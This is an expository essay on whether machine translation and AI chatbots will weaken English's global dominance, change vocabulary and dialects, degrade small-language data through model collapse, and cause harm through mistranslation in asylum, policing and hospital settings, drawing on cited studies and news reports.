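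Ostler (2009), in *The Jungle Is Neutral*, compared English with Latin after the arrival of printing. During the 16th and 17th centuries, publishers switched from Latin to French, English, German and other local languages. Printing had seemed certain to strengthen Latin, since most early printed books were in it and its readers lived all over western and central Europe. But books were expensive to transport, and more people near any press could read the local language than Latin. Merchants with little Latin were also gaining influence, and governments favoured their own languages. In 1539, for example, the French king François I ordered officials to write documents in French.

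Ostler admitted that the translation software of 2009 was disappointing, but he expected machine translation to weaken English as the printing press had weakened Latin. Marsh writes in *Tongues Twisted*, a review of Ostler's book, that it ends by predicting a world where "everyone will speak and write in whatever language they choose" and others will understand. Marsh objected that software might never cope with jokes, subtext or tone of voice, and would be of little use face to face. Progress since then has answered much of the first objection for writing in major languages, but less of the second.

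The comparison with Latin has other weaknesses. Latin was nobody's first language by then, while English has hundreds of millions of native speakers. The languages that replaced Latin were mostly the languages of powerful states. Many of François's subjects spoke Occitan or Breton, so his order replaced one language they didn't speak with another.

English could also lose ground for reasons unrelated to translation. Ostler cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Chinese people who thought children needed English to succeed fell from 92% in 2002 to 77% in 2008, when translation software was still poor.

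### Recent versions of the argument

Others have since repeated the prediction. The Dutch linguist Gaston Dorren expects technology rather than Mandarin to end English's dominance, according to Futurism's *English’s Reign as the “Global Language” Might End, Says Expert*. *Trans-Babelism Theory* (Tran, 2026) describes a possible world without a lingua franca but presents no measurements.

*How will AI Impact the English Language's Global Dominance?* (Portulans Institute, 2026) compares countries' digital readiness with their English proficiency. Between 2020 and 2024, China rose from 40th to 17th in an index of digital readiness while falling in a ranking of English proficiency. Across countries, English proficiency explained only 5% of the differences in readiness, and none after accounting for income. A country can evidently do well in technology without much English. But the analysis didn't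 measure translation, so it can't show that AI is making English less necessary.

In academic publishing, machine translation could reduce the need to know English without reducing the amount published in English. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Translations and the Dominance of the English Language* (2024) suggests that readers could soon translate research articles for themselves, which would let scientists publish in any language. But a Korean chemist could also draft a paper in Korean and submit a machine translation to an English-language journal. She would need less English but would still add to the number of English papers. Ostler's prediction is about how many people learn English, so counting English texts is a poor way to test it.

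### Translators' jobs and language skills

The strongest evidence on jobs comes from Oxford researchers Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), who report in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people adopted Google Translate after it became a phone app in 2010. The full paper by Llanos-Paredes and Frey compares 695 local labour markets. Areas that adopt the app quickly may differ from others in many ways, so they also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects adoption but has no other plausible link to translators' jobs. The result held up in this analysis and in placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

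Frey estimates that machine translation led to a total of about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would have been without it. Most of this was growth that didn't happen. The OECD notes that the number of language professionals in the United States almost tripled over 20 years, and that machine translation did not replace them between 2015 and 2019. Both findings can be true, because a profession can grow, but more slowly than it would have without the software.

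More recently, translators' position in the job market has worsened. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) reports that their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak and that their typical pay is now below the national average. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of writing and translation work on such marketplaces, where the number of jobs fell faster than the number of freelancers, increasing competition for each job.

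Translators' work has also changed, as many agencies now pay people to correct machine translations, a task called post-editing. One subtitle translator told the Financial Times that a big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Translators said that careful checking could be harder than translating from scratch, and many experienced ones refuse to do post-editing. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) suggests that the market is splitting, with lower-value work under threat but excellent translators still in demand.

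This evidence confirms that software can replace much of the work people used to pay translators to do, as Ostler's argument requires, but it doesn't show that anyone needs less English. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that better machine translation reduced US employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German language skills. This makes it easier to get by with English alone in a country where most people speak it.

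Ostler himself recognised this asymmetry in *The Language Perspective* (2015), where he distinguished between reading foreign texts in translation and translating one's own texts for foreigners. Readers who want to know what a foreign text says will put up with mistakes, but foreigners who never asked for a translation have little reason to read a bad one. He concluded that translation best serves people who already speak the dominant language, and spares them the effort of learning others. The argument also applies to other very large languages. Better software makes translating one's own texts for foreigners more useful, but at the time Ostler expected English speakers to benefit first.

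### Are people learning fewer languages?

Language study at US colleges was declining before chatbots existed. Enrolment in languages other than English peaked at 1.67 million in 2009 and had fallen to 1.18 million by 2021, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). The 16.6% drop after 2016 was the steepest since the enrolment census began in 1958. Part of that drop reflects a fall in total student numbers, which the college association AAC&U puts at 8% between 2016 and 2020.

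Translation software alone doesn't explain the differences between languages. Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023) reports that enrollment fell by 33.6% in German and 27.4% in Arabic but rose by 38.3% in Korean, although Google Translate handled all three. Students probably took up Korean because they liked Korean music and television, and translation apps don't make those less attractive. The census behind these figures also ended before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't measure the effect of current systems.

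马 (2026) reports in *这是今年跌得最惨的专业* that the University of Science and Technology of China plans to end its English degree and that other Chinese universities have stopped admitting students to translation courses. 马 blames AI, but the employment figures cited are for people who graduated in 2023, when chatbots were only months old. These degrees also train specialists, a tiny share of the people who learn English in China.

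For ordinary learners, the figures conflict:

- English is nearly universal in European schools. Eurostat's *Foreign language learning statistics* (2023) gives its share in 2020 as 96% of pupils in general upper-secondary courses and 79% in vocational ones. Newer Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus shows big gap in language learning between school levels* (2025) are 96.0% and 80.1%. Many pupils have no choice, so these numbers would change slowly even if interest collapsed.
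- English was the most popular language on the learning app Duolingo in 135 countries in 2024, according to CIOL's *2024 Duolingo Language Report*, and in 154 in 2025, according to SQ Magazine. People choose what to study on the app, but a ranking doesn't show how many are studying.
- At the language school Berlitz, English slipped from 65.3% of online students in 2022 to 63.3% in 2025, as Berlitz's *Global language learning trends 2025 vs. 2024* reports. This is a small change at one company.
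- The number of people going abroad to study English fell by about 6% in 2024, to just over a million, compared with more than 1.3 million in 2019. Education New Zealand's *Global demand for English language learning* (2026) attributes the drop to visa rules and costs and says that demand remains strong.

The difference between adult and junior students does fit Ostler's prediction. In early 2026, adults spent 10% less time at British English-language schools than a year before, while juniors spent 7% more, according to Spill's *UK’s ELT sector reports declining enrolments through first quarter of 2026*. Adults who want English for a specific job have the most reason to rely on software instead of lessons. But adults are also more likely to pay their own fees, so rising prices could produce the same pattern.

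### Live speech translation in 2026

Earbuds can now translate a conversation as it happens, though with a delay. In *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, Jewiss (2026) found that Apple's version worked in real situations without embarrassing mistakes, though it was neither perfect nor instant. In *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review*, Jennings (2026) called the translations from a $129 pair excellent. Written translations appeared almost immediately, while spoken ones took about seven seconds. But Egbon (2026) considers the technology far from mature in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*.

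A seven-second delay matters little to a tourist buying a train ticket, but it adds seven minutes to a ten-minute conversation in which people take turns of ten seconds each. Background noise and a weak signal can lengthen the delay. People in a business meeting could manage with it, but friends at dinner would probably switch to a language they share.

*The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn* (Cervantes, 2026) reports that the earbuds work with 54 languages. That is less than 1% of the world's languages, though most people speak at least one of the largest 54. These hands-on reviews show what the devices can do, but not how many people use them regularly or whether anyone has given up an English course because of them.

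### What translation can't supply

The journalist Lane Greene, who debated the question with Ostler, thinks machine translation will not displace English. In *The Great Debate 2*, Greene (2018) argues that young Europeans make friends, play games and watch undubbed films in English, and no longer treat it as a tool for getting a job. Danish children start learning it in their first year of school, and Greene finds that they speak it far more easily than their parents' generation. He also expected language-learning software to improve faster than machine translation.

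Ostler (2018), in *The Great Debate 2*, replied that more teaching doesn't prove more demand, and that translation is available everywhere while good English lessons aren't. Both have a point, because people learn English for different reasons. A simple rule makes the difference clear. Suppose that an adult learns a language when

$$(1-q)A + R > C$$

where $A$ is the value of being able to read, work and deal with officials in the language, and $q$ is the share of that value that translation can supply instead. $R$ is the value of what translation can't supply, such as friendships and status, and $C$ is the cost of learning. The table uses invented values, with a cost of 40 in every case.

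| Learner | $A$ | $R$ | $q$ | Value without translation | Value with translation | Still learns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean engineer learning English to read manuals | 60 | 10 | 0.9 | 70 | 16 | No |
| Danish student learning English for friends and a career abroad | 60 | 50 | 0.9 | 110 | 56 | Yes |
| Quechua speaker learning Spanish | 80 | 20 | 0.3 | 100 | 76 | Yes |
| Spanish-speaking nurse learning Quechua | 30 | 15 | 0.3 | 45 | 36 | No |

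Greene's young Danes resemble the second row, and translation wouldn't stop them learning English. It could still help Danish, for example by letting a university with some foreign staff use Danish textbooks and hold meetings in Danish. Greene's point about learning software also matters, because a good AI tutor lowers $C$. If it lowered the nurse's $C$ from 40 to 30, she would learn Quechua after all.

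### National languages and smaller ones

Machine translation is already good between English and languages such as Korean or Danish, but it is much worse for Quechua, so a Quechua speaker still needs Spanish. Good translation between English and Spanish could make English less necessary in Peru, but it may also increase Quechua speakers' need for Spanish, because anyone who knows Spanish can now also use most of what people write in English.

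Ostler hoped machine translation could instead extend the use of minority languages and raise their status, since their speakers would no longer need a bigger language to communicate with the rest of the world. If translation to and from Quechua became excellent, a farmer could write to a ministry in Quechua and read the reply in Quechua. Live translation might also help where a group of Basque speakers now switches to Spanish because one person doesn't understand Basque, but the delay would have to be much shorter than seven seconds.

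But good translation would also give other people less reason to learn the minority language. CCR Voices warns that relying on AI translation can make people less willing to learn languages, but it gives no data. If American employers drop Spanish requirements from job adverts because software can handle the language, a Welsh council might do the same with Welsh. Jobs that require Welsh give parents a practical reason to choose Welsh-medium schools and newcomers a reason to take lessons. In models of language shift that include bilinguals, such learners help keep the weaker language alive.

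No study has measured this effect on a minority language. The effect would probably be weakest among families who already speak the language at home, because their children learn it without lessons and mostly for reasons included in $R$.

### Telling the two predictions apart

The prediction that translation weakens English and the prediction that AI spreads it disagree about several things that researchers could measure.

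| What to measure | If translation weakens English | If AI spreads English |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts that ask for English in countries such as South Korea or Brazil | Fewer, especially for work that translation does well | As many or more |
| Voluntary English courses | Adults with practical motives leave first | Enrolment holds or grows |
| Language that bilingual people use with a chatbot that works equally well in both | Their own language gains | English keeps or increases its share |
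| International meetings and university teaching | More in local languages, with live translation | More in English |

The evidence could support both predictions in different places. Koreans could study less English while students in Curaçao use more of it with chatbots. Neither prediction about English would explain a faster shift from Quechua to Spanish.

The most direct test would repeat Llanos-Paredes and Frey's study outside the English-speaking world. Researchers could compare regions of South Korea or Brazil where people took up translation apps at different speeds, and count job adverts that ask for English. They would need to allow for foreign trade, because a region that exports a lot may need both translation apps and English speakers. If translation is what reduces demand for English, the number of these adverts should change less for work that depends on personal relationships,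 such as sales, than for processing foreign paperwork.

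## Is AI-written text changing the languages themselves?

One study of news writing in 34 languages found that words AI models overuse have become more common in most of those languages since ChatGPT's release. Experiments also show that texts become more alike when people accept a model's suggestions or let it rewrite their work. There is much less evidence that AI has changed how people speak.

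These changes happen within a language, which makes them different from language shift. German could take on the verbs chatbots use most without losing any speakers. The two processes overlap in dialects, because a dialect disappears if all its speakers move to the standard form, even though the language survives.

Vanmassenhove (2025) argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* that researchers have paid too little attention to loss within languages. The "tail" is the many words and forms that people rarely use. Models favour what is statistically likely, so she expects rare forms to decline most. Spell-checkers and printing presses also favoured some forms over others, but people still wrote the text.

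### The same favourite words in 34 languages

To find out which words a model overuses, Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, sampled up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He gave the first half of each sentence to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it write the rest. He then compared 12-word stretches of the model's endings with the endings that journalists had written. The score for a word $w$ is

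$$\text{LPR}(w) = \ln \frac{c_M(w) + 0.5}{c_H(w) + 0.5}$$

where $c_M$ and $c_H$ are the numbers of model and human endings that contain the word. Adding 0.5 keeps the score finite when no human ending contains it. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, which gives a score of 5.75. The model used it over 300 times as often.

Juzek took the 20 highest-scoring content words in each language and counted them in real news from 2023 and 2024. Their use had risen by 15.1% on average, while the use of comparison words, which the model and journalists used equally often, had fallen by 4.5%. Use of the AI-favoured words rose in 26 of the 34 languages, with the largest increases in Romanian (88.9%) and German (70.8%). It rose by 25.5% in English and fell by between 22% and 33% in Persian, Japanese and Korean.

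The model also overused words for similar concepts in unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among its 200 most overused content words in 24 languages, including Finnish, Turkish, Chinese and Indonesian. Nouns for importance were on the list in 20 languages, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. Juzek suggests that models learn these preferences mostly from English text and English-speaking raters, then carry them into other languages through shared internal concepts. His finding is about the model's output, and he doesn't claim that the languages themselves are becoming more alike.

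The rise in news writing is small in absolute terms. If "emphasize" had risen by the English average, it would have gone from 16 to about 20 in 100,000 endings, far below the model's 5,180. The average rise also shrinks to 9.9% when the count includes the top 50 words. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for this because the sentences aren't labeled by source. The changing mix might explain some of the decreases and some of the increases.

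### Do people talk like chatbots?

When "delve" appears in a written text, the writer may have chosen the word or pasted it from a chatbot. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied unscripted speech. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, about 22 million words, half from before 2022 and half from after. They counted 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI.

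Fourteen of the words became more common and six less common. Their combined use rose by about 23%, compared with a statistically insignificant 3% for 87 synonyms. Only five words showed statistically significant increases: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too few to rule out chance. "Realm" and "crucial" declined significantly.

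Even a real increase might have causes other than chatbots. Many of these words were already spreading before 2022, and models may have learned the trend from people. "Align" probably rose partly because technology podcasts now discuss how to align AI with human values. The mix of speakers also changed. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast for the two periods, but Lex Fridman's episodes got longer, and his share of all the words grew from about 21% to 31%.

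Nobody can observe how the same people would use language if ChatGPT didn't exist. Anderson and colleagues say that stronger evidence would require following people for years and recording how much AI text they encounter and how their word choices change. People can also start avoiding words they associate with AI. In medical research abstracts, the use of "delve" fell from about 22 times per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025, perhaps because writers had learned that it made them sound like a chatbot.

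### When a model suggests the next words

Experiments can show cause and effect more directly. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: descriptions of a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Some randomly chosen participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

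| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts whose writer's country a classifier identified | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the leave requests only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indian writers | 278 s | 180 s |
| Average time per text, American writers | 232 s | 161 s |

The leave requests are the most telling because they don't mention foods or holidays, such as biryani or Thanksgiving, that would reveal the writer's country. When writers had AI suggestions, the classifier did little better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group. Grammar correction doesn't explain the change, since errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

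The suggestions also changed what people wrote about. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Sushi was named in three essays by Indians who received suggestions, but no Indian writing without them chose it. People writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

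The study gives weaker evidence that Indians moved towards American style in particular. Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions moved Indian texts towards unassisted American writing (an effect size of 0.22) more than they moved American texts towards unassisted Indian writing (0.12), but both effects are small. Indians also took about 53% of their text from the model, compared with 42% for Americans, which might explain why their writing moved further. The experiment lasted minutes, so it can't show whether anyone wrote differently afterwards.

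### When a model rewrites a whole text

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of these were Reddit stories, local American news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. They scored each text on how complex its writing was and calculated how much the scores varied between texts within each month.

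After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined in all three collections, but the timing doesn't always suggest that AI was the cause. In the abstracts, it was already declining before the release, and then declined nearly three times as fast. In local news, it dropped sharply right at the release, when few reporters could have been using ChatGPT. The estimated share of AI-written text predicted later changes in the stories and abstracts, but not in local news.

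Sourati and colleagues also had three models rewrite stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed nearly the same, but variation in complexity usually fell, by 21% to 50% according to their summary. But Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when asked only to fix grammar and syntax. All three models are now old, and newer ones may follow a writer's style more closely.

Rewriting also made it harder for classifiers trained on original texts to infer writers' traits, such as age, gender and politics. When the classifiers were wrong, they tended to label writers as older, male or Democratic. Training them on rewritten texts as well might recover some of the lost accuracy. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes a similar effect in abstracts by researchers writing in a second language, which lose traces of the researchers' first language when a model rewrites them.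 The paper treats this result as an upper bound, because real authors rarely have a model rewrite everything.

A writer can benefit from AI even as writing in general becomes less varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more like one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, so it is hard to prevent the loss of variety by appealing to individual writers.

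### Dialects and the standard form

Models treat the standard form of a language as the normal one. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) reviews the evidence for English. In a 2024 test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties, replies to non-standard varieties showed 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning content and 9% more failures of comprehension than replies to standard American English. In another 2024 study, almost all the models tested did worse on reasoning problems in African American English than on the same problems in standard American English.

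In the most serious result, also from 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more likely to suggest that speakers of African American English should have less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes and be sentenced to death. Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the figures may not describe the systems of late 2026. But better scores on exams in standard English wouldn't show that the prejudice has gone, because those exams don't test for it.

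Models have trouble both reading and writing other varieties of English. When a researcher asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it exaggerated the local features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. Another linguist found that ChatGPT often slipped back into American English when he asked for British English. A student in Lagos who wants help with an essay in educated Nigerian English could get one in American English or in a caricature of Nigerian English.

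AI can also bring suspicion on people who have always used a word that chatbots favor, as the dispute over "delve" shows. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such formal words at school. A *Guardian* article had traced the word to African workers who helped train ChatGPT, but Ugwuanyi found little support for this in a large collection of online news. "Delve into" was most common in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Its overall frequency was stable until 2022 and then nearly tripled in 2023.

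AI could also make English more varied. The linguist Christian Mair describes a "standardisation paradox" in which models favour standard forms but also learn from Reddit posts and video transcripts in many kinds of English. Developers can also adapt a model to a dialect by adding small components instead of retraining the whole model. Ugwuanyi sees the potential but doubts that much of it will be realised while developers keep treating American and British norms as the standard for good English.

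### Bad translations in small Wikipedias

Machine-made text can exceed what speakers of a small language write online, a problem English doesn't face. The best-known case is the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, deleted almost everything when he took over managing it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles, and a growing number came from machine translators. Wehr thought perhaps only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed.

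Other Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the longer pages contained some machine-translated text. These are rough estimates, but bad articles matter because sites related to Wikipedia or the Bible supply most of the web text that developers collect for many small languages. A model trained on a bad Greenlandic article may produce more bad Greenlandic, which someone may then post online.

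The "doom spiral" in the headline is still mostly a prediction about AI models, not a finding about the languages. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, who hardly used its Wikipedia edition, so the errors there can't have had much effect on how they talk. The estimates also don't show how much worse any model became by training on such pages. The risk to people is greater where learners have few other sources. Vanmassenhove cites research on models that invented Irish words by giving English words Irish spellings, which a learner might not notice. Irish speakers sometimes do this too, so even an expert can find it hard to say which of these words are errors.

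Larger Wikipedia editions have editors who can respond to faulty AI translations. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that Wikipedia editors restricted several paid translators after finding that their AI translations had added false statements. An edition with one active volunteer can check far less of what is added.

### What happens when models learn from their own output

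Model collapse is the decline that can follow when models train on text from earlier models. The rarest forms disappear first. In experiments with translation software, Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that systems translated "president" into French as the masculine *président* more often than the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training on machine output, the systems stopped producing the feminine plural *présidentes*.

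A simple calculation shows why small languages are more exposed. Suppose that a form makes up a share $f$ of all words, and a model that knows this writes $n$ words. The chance that the form never appears is

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

If the next model trains only on those $n$ words, it can't learn the form. The table follows a form that occurs once in 10,000 words, assuming each model copies the frequencies in its training text exactly and writes the same amount of text for the next one to train on.

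| Words written in each round | Form lost after one round | Form lost after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | practically never | practically never |

Real models can build a word they have never seen out of smaller pieces, so they may lose forms more slowly than this calculation suggests. But they also tend to overuse whatever is common, which would speed up the loss. The calculation depends most on the assumption that developers discard the original human text in every round. If they keep that text in each new training set, the form stays available for every new model to learn.

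Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also note that the most catastrophic results in published experiments often come from replacing all the real data with synthetic text. They worry more about a gradual narrowing, in which models stay fluent but lose uncommon words and viewpoints. Synthetic text may also increase the amount of data needed for further progress. In one theoretical model they cite, reducing a language model's error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, and a hundred times as much if a tenth is synthetic. A language with little text doesn't have that much more data to use. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical model may be too pessimistic.

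Synthetic text can also help a small language if people make it carefully. *CoPiT* (2026) reports that translation of Mongolian in its traditional script generally improved as researchers added more synthetic examples. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) reports that examples generated from grammar books improved translation for Kalamang at every quantity tested, but made it worse for Mandan, a Native American language. With the largest quantity, the Mandan system began to produce grammatical notes instead of translations. A method that works for one language may fail for another, so someone has to test the results in each.

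Human involvement seems to help in other ways. In experiments Vanmassenhove describes, people and models developed small artificial languages. The models' languages were less varied than people's, but the difference shrank when people and models worked together. Filtering out machine-made text is hard to automate because a detector may mistake an unusual dialect for an error or for AI output, as Graham did with "delve". For a small language, fluent speakers who can correct or reject a text may be the only reliable filter.

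### When a common standard helps

Some loss of variety is useful. A school can't easily print a reading book in a language that every village spells differently, and a publisher will sell more copies if readers across a region accept the same written form. A model that spells Hakka consistently could help teachers who now correct three spellings of the same word.

Vanmassenhove accepts that other researchers may regard what she sees as flattening as a gain in efficiency. She gives printing as a precedent. It helped standardise spelling and grammar, but it also favoured some dialects over others. Speakers of the favoured dialect gained readers, while everyone else had to learn a written form that differed more from their own speech.

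A language can keep its dialects in speech while sharing a written standard, as German and Arabic do. Dialects are in greater danger if people also encounter only the standard in voice assistants and private messages, where schoolteachers have so far been unable to enforce it. A community that chooses a standard can decide what to leave out and revise it when speakers object. A model trained on whatever is online favors the most frequent forms, and in a small language the most frequent spelling may come from a Bible translation or a bad machine translator.

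## Who bears the costs, and who gains?

People who speak only a low-resource language are harmed most, because they can't switch to another language when an AI system works badly in their own. People who already speak English or another dominant language gain most, though speakers of some smaller languages now have a working tool for the first time. The best-documented harm comes from public services that use machine translation instead of an interpreter. Nobody knows how often translation errors change a decision.

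### People who can't switch, and people who can

A bad Quechua chatbot does little direct harm to an older woman in the Andes who speaks only Quechua, since she had no chatbot before. She is worse off if the health service then closes its telephone line and expects patients to use the chatbot. The harm depends on whether the older service stays open, as well as on how good the model is. Older people are especially at risk because, in a community that is switching to another language, they are the most likely to speak only the minority language, and many never learned to read it. The woman's granddaughter may use the chatbot in Spanish for her, but then the woman can't ask about an illness in private.

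Bilinguals can usually reduce their losses by switching languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports that the median model cost 2.2 times as much to run in Irish as in English and scored 58% as high. Nearly all Irish speakers also speak English, so they can avoid both problems by giving up Irish for that task. Someone who learned Spanish only at school loses more by switching to it, because it is harder to describe a pain or a family dispute in a second language.

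Children live with choices that adults make for them. If a school's AI tutor works only in Spanish, a Quechua-speaking six-year-old has to learn Spanish and arithmetic at the same time. But *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026) points out that studying a heritage language takes time a child could spend on something else, and that parents may find it a burden to use the language at home. A tutor that taught arithmetic in Quechua would ease this conflict, because the child would practise the language while learning another subject.

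Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, argues that the disadvantage goes beyond access. Mor applies the philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of "parity of participation", which requires that people have a fair share of resources, equal standing and a say in decisions. If a company released an excellent Quechua model without consulting Quechua speakers, for example, the speakers would have a fairer share of the technology but still no say in which dialect the model used or what the company did with their recordings.

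### Who gains

Native English speakers get the best answers without having to learn another language. Educated people who speak English as a second language get most of the same benefit. A lawyer in Lagos who works in English could use every new model from the day it was released, while a neighbour who speaks only Yoruba had to wait for the models to improve in Yoruba. AI can therefore widen gaps within a country as well as between countries.

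In Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo predicts that workers fluent in English will advance while others face new barriers to employment. He gives no wage data, and AI could also narrow the gap between these workers. A Vietnamese engineer with weak English can now use AI to write a client a good English email, which makes her colleague's fluency less valuable.

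Bilingual people who sell their language skills can lose income. Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that translates for refugees, reports that its Afghan translators support an average of 11 relatives with their earnings. If an aid agency replaces them with software, part of the money it saves is income those households lose.

Developers gain new customers, and can often add a language to an existing model for much less than a separate product would cost. The largest gain per person may go to people who had no usable tool before. A Yoruba speaker whose first usable assistant arrived in the past two years can now do things that were impossible before, while an English speaker notices little when a good model gets slightly better. These gains don't go to the largest groups first. Occhini and colleagues counted only one model for Chittagonian, which has about 13 million speakers.

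### Asylum files, police and courts

In the most widely reported failure, machine translation from Dari changed "I" to "we" in the statement of an Afghan woman applying for asylum in the United States. A translator told PBS in 2023 that the application then seemed to contradict the woman's first interview, which was enough for the judge to reject it. Asylum decisions often depend on whether a person's accounts agree, so a wrong pronoun can make an honest applicant seem to be lying.

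Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes another applicant, a domestic violence survivor who said her abuser was "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss", but many Spanish speakers use it for their father. Spanish is one of the best-resourced languages, so more training data alone wouldn't prevent every such error. In a third case, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

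These accounts give little evidence of how common the problem is. Respond Crisis Translation has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, and its founder, Ariel Koren, who used to work for Google Translate, speaks of countless errors. But the collective hasn't published a count of asylum decisions that depended on an error. The 40% figure that also circulates comes from one of the group's translators, quoted in Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, who estimated that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if they relied on machine translation. That is an experienced person's guess about a hypothetical situation, not a measured error rate. News reports and commentaries have also retold the pronoun case so often that it can look like several cases. The collective knows the subject well, but it provides human translation, so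 it has an interest in how machine translation is judged. Translation software has also improved since 2023, although probably less for Dari and Pashto than for Spanish.

In March 2023 OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions, including those on asylum, Rest of World reported. The European Union, by contrast, is moving towards more use of AI in asylum procedures. The European Commission announced a forum in January 2026 to speed up AI's adoption there, while the EU deferred the rules that would govern its use (Johari, 2026). New EU asylum rules that took effect in June 2026 also allow faster procedures at the border, which leave applicants less time to find and correct a mistranslation.

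Machine translation has also led to an arrest. In October 2017 Israeli police detained a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his Arabic caption, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. They released him after a few hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and a quick check by one would have prevented it.

There is less evidence from courts. The Lowy Institute reports that some people have gone through court proceedings with machine translation instead of an interpreter, but it doesn't name the courts or say how many people were affected. Defendants in that position might not understand the charge or their right to appeal, and would find it hard to complain about a translation they can't check.

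### Medical instructions, where machine translation can help

Hospitals provide better evidence because researchers can compare translations of the same text. *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* compares machine and professional translations of the instructions patients take home. Evaluators rated Google Translate and ChatGPT about as highly as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but the machines made many more errors that could affect a patient's care in Haitian Creole.

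| Haitian Creole translation by | Potentially clinically significant errors |
|---|---|
| Professional translators | 8.3% |
| Google Translate | 23.3% |
| ChatGPT | 33.3% |

The percentages are all consistent with 60 ratings per method, a sample so small that the difference between the two machines could easily be due to chance. The gap between the machines and the professionals is less likely to be chance. The test is from 2024, and newer models may do better.

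Machine translation into Spanish and Portuguese could greatly benefit patients. More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to the Lucile Packard Foundation for Children's Health, and patients who use other languages suffer more adverse events. Many of them speak Spanish. If a professional translation would take two days and the family is leaving in an hour, they may otherwise go home with instructions in English. In that case, even a flawed Haitian Creole translation might be better than nothing if a nurse also goes through the instructions with an interpreter, but it is worse than nothing if the hospital uses it to replace the interpreter.

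Hospitals can't safely leave the checking to software either. Researchers at CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, noted that general-purpose models for comparing the meaning of texts may fail to distinguish "daily" from "twice daily", a difference that doubles a patient's daily dose.

### People who supply the data

Someone has to write, record, transcribe and check the text and speech that models learn from. Developers could collect most of the English text from the web, but for a small language they need people to produce it, and the work per person rises as the number of speakers falls. If a speech system needs 100 hours of recordings, 10,000 volunteers could each read aloud for 36 seconds, while 20 elderly speakers would each have to read for five hours. Transcribing the recordings takes far longer than making them.

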